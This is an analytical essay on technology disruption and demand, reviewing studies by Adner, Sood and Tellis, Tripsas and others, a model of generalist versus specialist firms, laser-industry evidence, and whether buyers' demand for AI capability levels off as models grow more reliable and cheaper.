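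The most likely reason notebooks overtook desktops in shipments is that many desktop users valued portability, especially once wireless networks let them work away from a desk. A buyer who would pay $200 for portability will choose a notebook that costs $150 more, even if she would also have liked a faster machine. Adner's mechanism concerns customers who don't value the new product's distinctive features, so the notebook case is weak evidence for or against it. Higher shipments also don't show that notebooks replaced desktops, since some people bought a notebook and kept their desktop.

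### A test on thirty-six technologies

Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, tested disruption theory on a much broader sample. They included all 36 platform technologies ever commercialised in seven markets: electrical lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. Each platform technology rests on a distinct scientific principle, so light-emitting diodes and incandescent bulbs count as two, while tungsten and carbide filaments count as one. Including technologies that never left a niche avoids the bias of studying only famous upsets.

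Sood and Tellis chose one primary measure of performance for each market, such as dots per square inch for printers. A new technology makes a *lower attack* if it is worse than the best existing technology on this measure when it enters, and an *upper attack* if it is better. They then looked for different kinds of disruption:

- *Technology disruption* occurs when the new technology overtakes the old one on the primary measure.
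- *Firm disruption* occurs when a firm using the new technology gains a larger market share than the largest firm using the technology that led the market.
- *Demand disruption* occurs when products based on the new technology together outsell those based on the old one.

Demand disruption is closest to what Adner's model describes. Sood and Tellis did not estimate it separately, because in their data it generally occurred with firm disruption or soon after. Their results on firm disruption are therefore the nearest substitute for evidence on the demand-side models.

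They estimated the *hazard* of disruption, which is roughly the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. For firm disruption, their equation has the form

ln *h* = baseline + *a*₁*E* + *a*₂*L* + *a*₃*S* + *a*₄*C* + *a*₅*O* + *a*₆*P* + λ

The baseline changes with the years since entry. *E* is 1 if an entrant introduced the technology, *L* is 1 for a lower attack, *S* is 1 for a small firm, and *C* is 1 if the new technology was cheaper than the dominant one at entry. Each is 0 otherwise. *O* is the technology's order of entry into its market, *P* is its percentage improvement over the past year, and λ stands for unmeasured differences between technologies. A coefficient of 0.35, for example, multiplies the hazard by e^0.35, or 1.42.

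The table sets the estimated multipliers beside simple counts. The counts are worked out from the percentages that Sood and Tellis give.

| Characteristic at entry | Firm disruptions among technologies with it | Firm disruptions among the others | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower attack | 5 of 17 (29%) | 3 of 19 (16%) | 0.07 |
| Introduced by an entrant | 3 of 19 (16%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 0.05 |

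Sood and Tellis conclude from the first multiplier that a lower attack reduces the hazard of firm disruption. They also conclude, from the small number of cases, that lower attacks rarely disrupt firms. The published version of *Demystifying Disruption* repeats both claims. But by their own percentages, technologies that entered from below disrupted firms more often than those that entered from above.

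Part of the conflict may arise because the equation includes yearly improvement. The coefficient on lower attacks therefore compares a technology that started behind with one that started ahead and improved at the same rate, and the first is naturally less likely to win. Christensen and Adner both expect an inferior technology to win by improving, so holding improvement constant removes much of what they set out to explain.

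The estimates also rest on eight firm disruptions, very few for an equation with six explanatory variables and a changing baseline. When Sood and Tellis let the variables interact, their model failed to produce an answer, probably because there were so few disruptions. The counts are too small to show that lower attacks are more dangerous, but they make it hard to accept that a lower attack cuts the risk by 93 percent.

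### Were the technologies from below cheaper?

Only 2 of the 17 technologies that entered from below were cheaper than the dominant technology at the time, as were 2 of the 19 that entered from above. Inferior new technologies were therefore about as likely as superior ones to be cheaper than the dominant technology.

This counts heavily against Christensen's description of disruptive technologies as typically simpler and cheaper from the start, but much less against Adner's model. Adner's mechanism requires a lower unit price when mainstream customers switch, which may be many years after entry, and Sood and Tellis recorded relative price only at entry. In Adner's disruption run, mainstream customers first buy the invader's product 17 periods after some of them can first use it.

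Adner and Zemsky's model even gives a reason to expect a newcomer's price to be high at first. In the earlier example built on it, the newcomer charges more than the established firms until it starts selling to mainstream customers. A researcher who recorded its price at entry would class the newcomer as expensive.

Sood and Tellis repeated their analysis for the printer market, using resolution per dollar. All five printing technologies cost more than the dominant technology when they entered, but inkjet printing, which IBM introduced, later overtook dot-matrix printing on that measure, in 1987.

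Their other price result favours the demand-side models. A technology that was cheaper at entry had a 42 percent higher hazard of firm disruption and a 13 percent higher hazard of technology disruption. Sood and Tellis present this as the only thing the theory gets right. But only four of the 36 technologies were cheaper at entry, two from each kind of attack, so the result could easily depend on one or two of them.

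Sood and Tellis (2014), in a later summary also called *Demystifying Disruption*, add that price mattered less than quality, and that expensive technologies succeeded when they were superior. This is consistent with the unit-price mechanism, because a better product needs no discount. The sample cannot show whether a low price matters more for an inferior technology than for a superior one, because it has only two cheap technologies in each group.

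Sood and Tellis also leave out the case that started the discussion, the steps from 8-inch to 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, because they treat all magnetic storage as a single technology. They measure computer memory in megabytes per square inch and list capacity as a secondary attribute. But drive buyers in Christensen's account cared about total capacity, and a small drive can store data densely while holding little in total.

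Their finding on lighting has a similar problem. Incandescent bulbs outsold discharge lamps for decades after falling behind them in lumens per watt, a measure of how efficiently a lamp uses electricity. Customers may have been satisfied and unwilling to pay for better performance, or they may have cared more about the price of the bulb or how simple it was to use. Without knowing what they valued, we cannot tell whether their demand for performance had levelled off.

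Two of their other findings are more directly relevant to the models. New technologies nearly always brought a new attribute that appealed to a niche, such as the compactness of liquid-crystal displays or the large screens of plasma displays. But competition for mainstream customers continued on the primary measure of performance. This fits Adner's picture, in which a new attribute wins the invading technology a niche, but mainstream customers can use it only once it performs well enough.

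Technologies also improved much less steadily than the models assume. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost twenty years, fell behind arc-discharge lighting, and then improved suddenly and regained the lead. In a market like this, a calculation that assumes constant yearly rates of improvement, such as the one for Christensen's drives, could misdate an invasion by decades.

### Measuring what the next unit is worth

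None of this shows directly that customers pay less for each added unit of performance. The obvious way to test this is a *hedonic regression*, which relates the prices of many products to their attributes. It might find that each extra 10 MB adds $40 to the price of a drive. Although this method measures market prices well, it is a poor way to learn how customers' willingness to pay changes as performance improves.

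In Adner and Levinthal's simulation, each added point of performance raises the price by 0.24, even though customers value each point less than the one before. A hedonic regression that compared products just before and after an improvement would therefore find a premium of 0.24 per point every time. That premium reflects the firms' costs and markup, so the regression would not detect the decline in customers' willingness to pay.

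A *conjoint study* avoids this problem by asking people to choose between hypothetical products at different prices. The bookkeeper from the beginning would pay $150 to go from 20 to 40 MB and $50 to go from 40 to 60. If researchers offered her both choices at enough different prices, they would find both amounts. But if they fitted a straight line to her answers, they would conclude that each step was worth $100 and miss the decline. The shape researchers assume for the curve can therefore determine in advance whether a study finds a decline.

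This limits what Goettler and Gordon's estimates for processors can prove. They estimate that buyers would pay $51 for a chip that is 20 percent faster, but their equation assumes that an equal percentage improvement is always worth the same amount. Because the equation uses the logarithm of speed, each further point on an index of speed is worth less. Moving from 100 to 120 is worth $51, and moving from 300 to 320 is worth about $18. The $51 came from buyers' behaviour, but with this equation that behaviour could not have shown that a 20 percent improvement was worth less as chips got faster.

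Whether customers value a given percentage improvement less as performance rises matters a great deal for disruption. If they don't, a rival that stays a fixed percentage behind gets no closer to winning them. A test would have to let the value of a percentage improvement vary with performance, and compare the same customers' choices at several performance levels at one point in time. Comparing different years would not be enough, because new software may have raised the customers' requirements in between.

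### When customers change their minds

In Adner's model, and in Sood and Tellis's account of the theory, customers' preferences stay the same. Real customers' preferences may change, and this can lead them to adopt a new technology even if their demand for improvement hasn't levelled off.

In *Customer preference discontinuities*, Tripsas (2008) made this argument from the history of typesetters, the machines that prepare text for printing. The industry moved to analog phototypesetters, then to phototypesetters using cathode-ray tubes, and later to laser imagesetters. Tripsas attributes all three transitions to abrupt changes in what customers wanted, and calls the longer pattern, in which gradual change alternates with sudden breaks, a *preference trajectory*.

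Adner's score formula can represent such a break. A drive with 16 points of capacity and 4 of portability sells at the same price as a drive with 10 of each. A desktop maker whose weight on capacity is 0.9 prefers the first. If her weight falls below about 0.66, she prefers the second, even though neither the products nor their prices have changed. An observer could mistake this for a satisfied customer switching to a worse product, but the second drive is now better by her own weights.

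The typesetter study therefore supports looking at customers, but it also offers a rival to Adner's explanation. It covers one industry, and a historian who knows that a transition happened may easily find a change in preferences that came before it. A stronger test would record customers' trade-offs before and after the new technology arrived. If customers still gave each product feature the same weight, that would support Adner's explanation.

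Demand also may not determine which firms survive. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, used data on the same industry from 1886 to 1990 to study why established firms sometimes fail and sometimes prosper when technology changes radically. The study emphasizes complementary assets, such as a sales and service network, that a firm can keep using with a new technology. Even if customers' preferences explain why the industry changed machines, these assets explain why some of the old manufacturers survived the change.

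Firms may cause some of the changes in preference. In *Reshaping demand landscapes*, Vinokurova (2019) combines a model of customers' preferences with research in marketing and psychology to study how firms change those preferences as well as adapt products to them. If an incumbent persuaded its customers to care more about the attribute on which its product is strongest, their preferences would overlap less with those of the invader's segment, and a forecast based on the earlier overlap would be wrong.

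### Can anyone measure overlap and asymmetry in advance?

In principle, a conjoint study could estimate overlap and asymmetry. If a product has 10 points each of capacity and portability, a customer whose weight on capacity is 0.9 will give up portability at a rate of nine points per extra point of capacity. A customer whose weight is 0.5 will trade them one for one. Asking customers in both segments about such trades would reveal their weights, from which overlap and asymmetry can be calculated.

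The survey answers would have to be quite precise. Suppose the true weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and a survey can place each only within 0.1. The overlap could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and the symmetry anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. Adner used an overlap of 0.8 in his convergence run. The survey would give good reason to think the relationship was lopsided, but the degree of overlap would remain very uncertain.

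No one appears to have published such estimates for an invasion that had not yet happened. Mount related the distance between segments' preferences to disruption in disk drives, but studied the industry in retrospect. Sood and Tellis tried to forecast disruption with a simpler version of their hazard model. They left out one technology at a time, fitted the model to the others, and predicted the outcome for the omitted one from what was known at its entry. For firm disruption, the model correctly identified 63 percent of the technologies that caused it and 71 percent of those that did not. With eight disruptions among 36 technologies, that means about 13 predicted disruptions, of which five occurred. None of the model's variables measures customers' preferences, so the forecasts do not test whether including overlap or asymmetry would have improved them.

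Survey respondents may also be unfamiliar with the attribute that matters, because new technologies often introduce new attributes. A buyer who has never used a portable computer can hardly say how much disk capacity she would give up for a lighter machine. Prototypes help, but Seagate showed its 3.5-inch prototypes to existing customers, so it could learn only that segment's weights. To estimate the overlap, Seagate would also have needed to ask the makers of portable computers, who were not yet its customers.

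## When does one general product beat several specialised ones?

In the models so far, each firm starts with one segment of customers and may later invade another. A firm can also design a single product for both segments from the start. This product suits neither segment perfectly, but the firm can spread development costs over more customers.

Strategy scholars have long disagreed about whether one general product can beat several specialised ones. Michael Porter warned in 1980 that a firm "stuck in the middle" loses price-conscious customers to cheaper rivals and demanding customers to better ones. Yet Toyota, McDonald's and Nike lead their industries with products that combine broad appeal and low cost, and tests of Porter's claim have had mixed results. *Specialist versus Generalist Positioning* (Adner, Ruiz-Aliseda and Zemsky, 2016) models when each view is correct. In *Stuck in the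 Middle With You*, a Tuck School of Business article about this research, Adner says the answer depends on how scalable a firm's investment is and how much consumers' preferences vary.

### Two segments and two ways to buy quality

All customers in this model prefer higher quality, but one segment will pay more for it. A customer will pay *a*√*d* for a product of quality *d*, so each further increase in quality adds less to what she will pay. The taste for quality, *a*, is higher in the high-end segment than in the low-end one, and *h* is the ratio of the two tastes.

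Suppose *a* is 20 in the low-end segment and 38 in the high-end segment, so *h* is 1.9. For a product of quality 100, a low-end customer would pay $200 and a high-end customer $380. (The dollar figures here and below are illustrative and follow from the model's formulas.)

Firms can choose between two technologies. With the first, each point of quality adds $1 to the cost of every unit, as leather seats add to the cost of every car. With the second, part of the quality comes from a fixed investment, such as research, which costs the same however many units the firm sells. Self-driving cars involve both kinds of cost, since the software is a fixed cost but every car needs its own sensors.

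*Scalability* is the share of the cost of quality that is fixed and so can be spread over more customers. Adner and colleagues measure it by *f*, the fraction of quality that comes from fixed investment. *K* is the cost of one point of quality bought entirely through fixed investment, and *m* is the number of customers in each segment.

Suppose *m* is 1,000 and *K* is $1,400. With the first technology, a firm pays $1 per customer for a point of quality. Buying that point through fixed investment would take $1.40 per customer if the firm serves one segment, but $0.70 if it serves both. Specialists therefore use the first technology and a generalist uses the second. This holds whenever *K* is between *m* and 2*m*, as the model assumes.

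### The best quality for each firm

A specialist should improve its product until one more point of quality adds as much to its customers' willingness to pay as it adds to the unit cost. This happens at

*d* = *a*²/4

The product then costs *a*²/4 to make, and the customer would pay *a*²/2 for it. The value it creates, which is willingness to pay minus cost, is therefore *a*²/4. In the example, the low-end specialist (Porter's "cost leader") makes a product of quality 100 that creates $100 of value per customer. The high-end specialist (the "differentiator") makes a product of quality 361 that creates $361 per customer. Together they create $461 for one customer from each segment.

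The generalist has to choose one quality for both segments. What matters to it is the average taste, *ā*, which is 29 in the example, and its average cost per point of quality for each customer,

*c* = 1 − *f* + *fK*/2*m*

which is 1 − 0.3*f* in the example. Its best quality is (*ā*/2*c*)², and it creates *ā*²/2*c* of value per pair of customers.

If *f* is 0, the generalist has no cost advantage. It chooses a quality of about 210 and creates $420.50 per pair, 8.8 percent less than the two specialists. This is the cost of compromise, and as a share of the specialists' value it equals

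(*h* − 1)² / 2(*h*² + 1)

A higher *f* lowers the generalist's cost. The generalist creates more value than the specialists once its percentage saving on the cost of quality exceeds the percentage of value lost through compromise. That gives the condition

*f* > (*h* − 1)² / [(*h*² + 1)(2 − *K*/*m*)]

In the example, the threshold is about 0.29. The generalist saves the most, 30 percent, when all its quality comes from fixed investment. Once *h* exceeds about 4.8, the loss from compromise exceeds this saving, and the specialists survive at any *f*.

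The total value decides whether a generalist can enter the market because of how the firms compete. Each firm sets a separate price for each segment and will cut that price to its unit cost if it is losing the segment. To win a customer, a firm must therefore leave her at least as well off as if she bought the rival's product at cost. A generalist that enters against two specialists can keep only the value it creates beyond theirs, and this must exceed its fixed investment.

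Because of the same price competition, the cost leader earns less when its own customers come to value quality more, as long as *h* is below 2. In the example, the two specialists each earn $81 per customer at first. If low-end customers' taste for quality rises from 20 to 24, the cost leader's earnings fall to $49 per customer, because the differentiator's product becomes a closer substitute.

### When can a generalist keep specialists out?

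A generalist can often hold a market that it could not have broken into. Its fixed investment is an obstacle to entry, but once it has spent the money, it can cut prices as low as its unit cost to fight off a newcomer.

If *f* is 0.2 in the example, a generalist would create $447 per pair of customers, less than the specialists' $461, so it would not enter against them. But if it is already in the market, its unit cost is only about $190, and a low-end customer would pay $309 for its product. It can therefore offer her a gain of up to $118. A cost leader could offer her at most $100, so it stays out. At this level of scalability, either arrangement can last, and the outcome may depend on which firms entered first or what firms expected of one another.

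To keep a cost leader out, the generalist needs

√*f* (*h* + 1) ≥ *h* − 1 + *f*(2 − *K*/*m*)

In the example, this requires an *f* of at least 0.11. The generalist must also prefer serving both segments to making a high-end product with the first technology. When *h* is above 2, this requires

*f* ≥ (*h*² − 2*h* − 1) / [*h*²(2 − *K*/*m*)]

The table gives the resulting thresholds for several values of *h*, with *K*/*m* at 1.4. The second column uses the stricter of the two conditions.

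| Ratio of tastes, *h* | A generalist can hold the market if *f* is at least | Specialists fail if *f* is above | The generalist's quality exceeds the differentiator's if *f* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.67 | Never |
| 5 | 0.93 | Never | Never |
| 6 | Never | Never | Never |

When both arrangements are possible, specialists create more total value, but the industry makes more profit with a generalist. At an *f* of 0.2, the two specialists together earn $162 per pair of customers, and the customers gain $299. A generalist with no rivals creates $447 of value per pair and keeps all of it as profit, because it can charge each segment the most its customers would pay. The threat of entry does not lower these prices, because the generalist can wait to cut them until a rival appears.

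The generalist's position depends on ignoring money it has already spent when it sets prices. If it refused to sell below average cost, with its fixed costs divided equally among all its customers, it would need an *f* of about 0.68 instead of 0.11 to keep the cost leader out. If *h* were also above about 2.1, it still could not keep the cost leader out at any *f*.

Dividing fixed costs equally can also make a segment worth keeping look unprofitable. Suppose *f* is 0.5 and a generalist competes against both specialists. Its accounts would show a loss of $6 on each low-end customer and a profit of $40 on each high-end one. But if the generalist dropped the low-end segment, the whole fixed cost would fall on the high-end customers, and it would lose $62 on each of them.

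### Dominating from the middle or from above

A generalist that outcompetes specialists usually offers an intermediate quality. At an *f* of 0.5 in the example, its best quality is 291, compared with 100 for the cost leader and 361 for the differentiator. Adner and colleagues call this dominating "from the middle". But quality becomes cheaper for the generalist as *f* rises. Once *f* exceeds

(1 − 1/*h*) / (2 − *K*/*m*)

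its product is better than the differentiator's, even though it has to suit low-end customers too. Adner and colleagues give the example of Barnes & Noble's book superstores, which had a wider selection than the independent bookshops that had served the high end of the market.

A generalist never offers lower quality than the cost leader, because its customers have a higher average taste for quality than the low-end segment alone, and because its cost of quality is lower.

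### Segments of different sizes

When the segments have *m*_L and *m*_H customers, specialists fail if

*f* > (*h* − 1)² / [(1/*m*_H + *h*²/*m*_L)(*m*_H + *m*_L − *K*)]

For a given total number of customers, the specialists are safest when the low-end segment is *h* times as large as the high-end one. In the example, about 1,310 of the 2,000 customers would then be low-end and 690 high-end, and the threshold would rise from 0.29 to 0.32. With 700 low-end and 1,300 high-end customers, it would fall to 0.23.

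Adding high-end customers makes quality more valuable on average, which helps the firm that can supply it most cheaply. But when high-end customers are a small minority, adding more also makes the market more mixed, so a compromise product serves it less well. This second effect is stronger if low-end customers outnumber high-end ones by more than *h* to 1.

### How far does the result extend?

The thresholds depend on the ratio of the two segments' tastes for quality, not on their level. If both segments valued quality twice as much, every firm would offer a better product, but the specialists would be no safer from a general product.

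The square root in the willingness-to-pay formula matters more, and Adner and colleagues do not vary it. Replacing it with a fourth root, so that willingness to pay levels off faster, lowers the example's threshold from 0.29 to 0.21. An exponent of three quarters, which makes willingness to pay level off more slowly, raises the threshold to 0.48. A flatter curve therefore helps the generalist if the ratio of tastes stays the same. It makes cheap quality worth less to customers, but it reduces the value lost to compromise even more, from 8.8 percent of the specialists' value with the square root to 2.1 percent with the fourth root.

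The assumption that *K* is larger than *m* rules out markets where even a specialist would buy quality through fixed investment. Software markets are probably often like this, because many customers can share the cost of writing a program. Suppose *f* is 0.5, *K* is still $1,400, and each segment has 7,000 customers instead of 1,000. Two specialists using the scalable technology would then create slightly more value than a generalist, because each has enough customers to make its fixed cost per customer small. This suggests that market growth can erode a generalist's advantage unless nearly all the cost of quality is fixed. It does not settle who would win, because specialists with fixed investments would also compete differently.

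The generalist in the model also sells only one product at one quality. A real firm could make a fixed investment once and sell a basic and an advanced version, which would avoid much of the loss from compromising on a single quality. Adner and colleagues leave multi-product firms to later work, along with markets where customers disagree about which product is better. Such disagreement would probably help specialists, because extra quality of one kind may not make up for a lack of another.

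A "general" product here is one that serves both segments, not one that performs many tasks, so the result does not directly apply to general AI agents. Improving a product that performs many tasks may require a separate investment for each task, or one investment may improve its performance on all of them. The model has only one kind of quality, so it cannot represent the difference between these cases.

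Scalability is also easy to misjudge. Early enthusiasts for massive open online courses expected one recorded course to serve huge numbers of students at little extra cost. Good courses turned out to need moderators and teaching assistants, whose cost rises with enrolment. In the model's terms, *f* was lower and *K* higher than the enthusiasts assumed. Students also differ in what they want from education, which makes a single course for everyone less attractive.

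### Selling a general component to specialists

A firm with a general technology can sell specialists a component that each adapts for its own customers, instead of competing with them. *Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) studies when firms choose this strategy. One of its examples is the design company IDEO, which has sold its general knowledge of product design to firms such as Apple and Samsung without entering their markets. 3M instead used its general knowledge of adhesives to enter markets such as home improvement and office supplies itself.

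A general component fits more markets but suits each one less well. Whether it is worth developing depends partly on how the firm plans to sell it. Suppose 100 buyers are spread evenly over five markets. A tailored component fits two markets and earns $10 per buyer, while a general one fits all five and earns $7. The firm could also make finished products, which earn twice as much per buyer, but it would have to pay for production and sales in each market. These cost $250 per market for a firm starting from nothing and $50 for one that can reuse what it already has.

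| Strategy | Profit with the tailored technology | Profit with the general technology | Gain from generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell components | $400 | $700 | $300 |
| Make finished products, starting from nothing | $300 | $150 | −$150 |
| Make finished products, reusing existing assets | $700 | $1,150 | $450 |

A firm starting from nothing does best by selling the general component, while a firm that already has factories and sales staff does best by entering all five markets. The best choice also depends on how buyers are spread across the markets. If 80 of the 100 buyers were in the two markets that the tailored component fits, it would earn $800 and the general component would earn $700.

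Conti and colleagues therefore expect generality and component sales to go together for firms without *downstream assets* (the means to make and sell finished products) and for firms whose potential buyers are spread evenly across markets.

### Evidence from the laser industry

They tested these predictions on 204 American laser firms between 1993 and 2001. Some sold lasers to other manufacturers, some built complete laser systems for uses such as surgery or welding, and some did both. Some types of laser are more general than others. An alexandrite laser can be used in both dermatology and industrial drilling, but a krypton fluoride laser works only for the drilling. They scored each type by the share of 96 applications it could serve, and counted a firm as investing in generality if its average score rose from one year to the next.

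A correlation between generality and component sales would not show that one makes the other more attractive, so the researchers used a change in the law. Between 1994 and 1999, six states introduced safety rules that made laser systems more expensive to build by requiring registration, inspections and injury reports. The rules had much less effect on firms that sold only lasers. If generality and component sales reinforce each other, a rule that pushes firms towards selling components should also lead them to develop more general lasers. The researchers compared changes among firms in these states with changes among firms elsewhere.

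The rules discouraged firms from making systems. The number of system makers in the affected states fell by about 15 percent relative to other states. The yearly chance that a firm selling only lasers would also start making systems fell from about 12 percent to 8 percent.

The table shows how the rules changed the probability that a firm invested in generality and sold only components in new markets. This probability was about 14 percent across the sample.

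| Firms | Change in percentage points | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | +3 | 0.35 |
| Without downstream assets | +10.5 | 0.059 |
| With downstream assets | About 0 | 0.94 |
| Buyers spread more evenly (75th percentile) | +13 | 0.001 |
| Buyers more concentrated (25th percentile) | −8.5 | 0.003 |

The pattern fits both predictions, and the average effect is small because the rules affected firms differently. The result for firms without downstream assets just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

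The result for the spread of buyers looks stronger, though its direction is more credible than its size. The table's more and less concentrated groups of buyers are almost equally concentrated, equivalent to about 3.5 and 3.8 equally large markets, and such a small difference seems unlikely to turn a fall of 8.5 points into a rise of 13. In a simpler linear version of the analysis, which also allows for different trends in each state, the reported coefficients imply rises of about 4 and 8 points.

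The measure of generality is an average, so a firm that just stopped selling its most specialised laser would count as having invested in generality. Events particular to one or two states could also have affected the results, because only six states changed their rules.

Conti and colleagues checked several other explanations. States' political and economic characteristics did not predict which states would introduce rules, and firms did not move to avoid the rules. The main findings also held when they compared each firm only with itself over time. However, they did not study whether firms' choices were profitable, so their conclusion assumes that firms knew which choices would benefit them.

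In *Specializing in general purpose technologies as a firm long-term strategy*, Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019) study when firms keep supplying general components as they age, rather than moving into finished products as is commonly expected. Because these suppliers need specialised firms to sell to, Conti and colleagues suggest that the strategy may be less viable in young industries, where suitable buyers can be scarce.

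## Does demand for AI capability level off?

*Demand saturation* is the point beyond which more AI capability adds little to what buyers will pay. This point varies by buyer and by use. A travel agency that uses an AI model to translate hotel descriptions may gain nothing from a better one, while a software company may pay for the better model because it can fix bugs that the old one could not.

More capability can add very little to any one task and still be worth a lot to a buyer with many tasks. AI use is a separate matter, since it can grow simply because AI has become cheaper.

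### From one task to many

Suppose we can place an AI system's capability and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. A buyer gets nothing from a task until the system's capability reaches its difficulty. From then on, the task is worth

(1 + *c* − *t*)^0.25

where *c* is the capability and *t* is the difficulty. This is the curve of Adner and Levinthal's single customer, with the same exponent. The easiest task, with a difficulty of 0, is worth 1.8 at a capability of 10 and 2.1 at a capability of 20. Doubling the system's capability makes this task only 18 percent more valuable.

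Now suppose the buyer has 20 tasks. The table shows their total value in two cases. In the middle column, the tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 20. In the last column, most tasks are easy, and the number of tasks at each difficulty falls steadily to zero as difficulty approaches 20. These figures are illustrative calculations, not data.

| Capability | Total value, evenly spread tasks | Total value, mostly easy tasks |
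|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 15 | 25 | 33 |
| 20 | 35 | 38 |
| 40 | 47 | 48 |

When tasks are evenly spread in difficulty, each improvement in capability is worth more than the one before until the system can do the hardest task. Raising capability from 10 to 20 more than doubles the total value, and three quarters of the gain comes from tasks the system could not do before. Going from 20 to 40 adds only about a third because the system can already do every task.

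When most of a buyer's tasks are easy, the value of further improvement starts to shrink almost at once. A buyer with many tasks will therefore stay interested in more capability only if many of them are difficult, or if a few difficult ones are worth a great deal. New tasks can also appear and raise the capability she needs, just as new software kept raising the computing power that owners of personal computers needed.

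Surveying this buyer only about her current uses would understate how much she would gain from greater capability. At a capability of 10, she can do half of the evenly spread tasks. Doubling capability would raise the value of those tasks by 31 percent, but it would raise the value of all her tasks, including those she can't yet do, by 131 percent.

### Long tasks and reliability

Tasks can also be difficult because they are long. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish it 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 90 percent of the time. If a finished task is worth $100 and a failed one nothing, this improvement raises the average value of an attempt from $37 to $90, even though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

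Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument in general form. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with probability *s* has about

ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps.

A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so progress on long tasks can continue while scores on short ones barely move.

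The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. Nearly all models did the first step almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best completed fewer than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

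Accuracy fell partly because the models' earlier mistakes remained in the text they were working from. When the researchers planted more errors in that text, the models made more errors of their own. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The best of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. An agent that is 99 percent accurate but fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9 percent accurate and never corrects itself.

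However, the value of added reliability also levels off. Raising accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent lifts the success rate on the 100-step task from 90 to 99 percent, which adds only $9 to the value of an attempt. Further gains are worth much more to a buyer with a 1,000-step task.

Extra reliability is worth less when the buyer can cheaply check the result and try again. Suppose each attempt at a 100-step task costs $1, checking the result costs $2, and the buyer retries until the result is right. At 99 percent accuracy per step, she needs 2.7 attempts on average and spends about $8.20. At 99.9 percent, she needs 1.1 and spends about $3.30. The more reliable system is worth only about $5 more per task, compared with $54 when she has one attempt and cannot check the result. This assumes that failures are independent, since retrying does not help if the task is beyond the system.

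### How fast is a given level of capability getting cheaper?

A buyer who has reached saturation will look for a cheaper model that is good enough, so it matters how quickly such models arrive. Sellers of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, usually charge developers by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Prices per token are hard to compare because some models use many more tokens than others to answer the same question.

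In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by estimating the cost of running entire benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On one set of graduate-level science questions, about half of the improvement in scores coincided with higher spending.

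Together these trends imply a large discount for buyers content with last year's capability. Even at the slower rate for each trend, last year's best performance now costs a fifth of what it did a year ago, while this year's best costs three times that original price. The older level is therefore 93 percent cheaper than the new one. A buyer who still chooses the new one must value a year of progress highly, at least for some tasks.

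*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year, though the 95 percent interval runs from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the total fall came in two months, when new models arrived, and prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

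Zhu withdrew an earlier finding that the price of a completed task had fallen. Zhu could not establish whether it had, mainly because all the figures for tokens per task came from the summer of 2026. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a given level of capability, as do Emberson and Roodman, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The cheapest adequate model matters most to a satisfied buyer who is willing to switch. Buyers who stay with one supplier will see smaller savings, because sellers of proprietary models rarely cut the price of an existing model.

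### Which models do developers choose?

The most detailed public data on buyers' choices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these data with records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. It measures capability with an index that averages eight benchmarks, given here on a 100-point scale.

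In December 2025 the best model scored above 70, but 90 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 60 or less, and the median was 44. Usage on Azure, whose customers probably include more established firms, was also concentrated well below the frontier. For most of this work, the best model was evidently not worth its higher price or other drawbacks, such as slower answers.

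However, the median had been only 30 in January, so buyers were moving to more capable models. The average price they paid stayed at about $1 per million input tokens. Demirer and colleagues consider this consistent with demand for better models.

On the simplest line fitted to the data, a model with one more point of capability costs 3.9 percent more. A buyer who pays $1 can therefore get another point for about 4 cents, and she should stop where the next point is worth exactly that to her. If prices fall and she moves from 30 points to 44 while still paying $1, the next point must again be worth about 4 cents to her, so her willingness to pay for another point has not declined.

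But this conclusion requires that the same buyers were doing the same work at both dates, which they were not. Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over half by the end of the year, according to Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*. Programmers use more capable models than most other customers, so the median could have risen even if no individual buyer had upgraded. (OpenRouter produced that study with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it.)

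Sellers also often charge about the same for a new version as for the old one. Even a satisfied customer takes the better of two products at the same price, as in Adner and Levinthal's simulation, so such upgrades are weak evidence of what she would pay.

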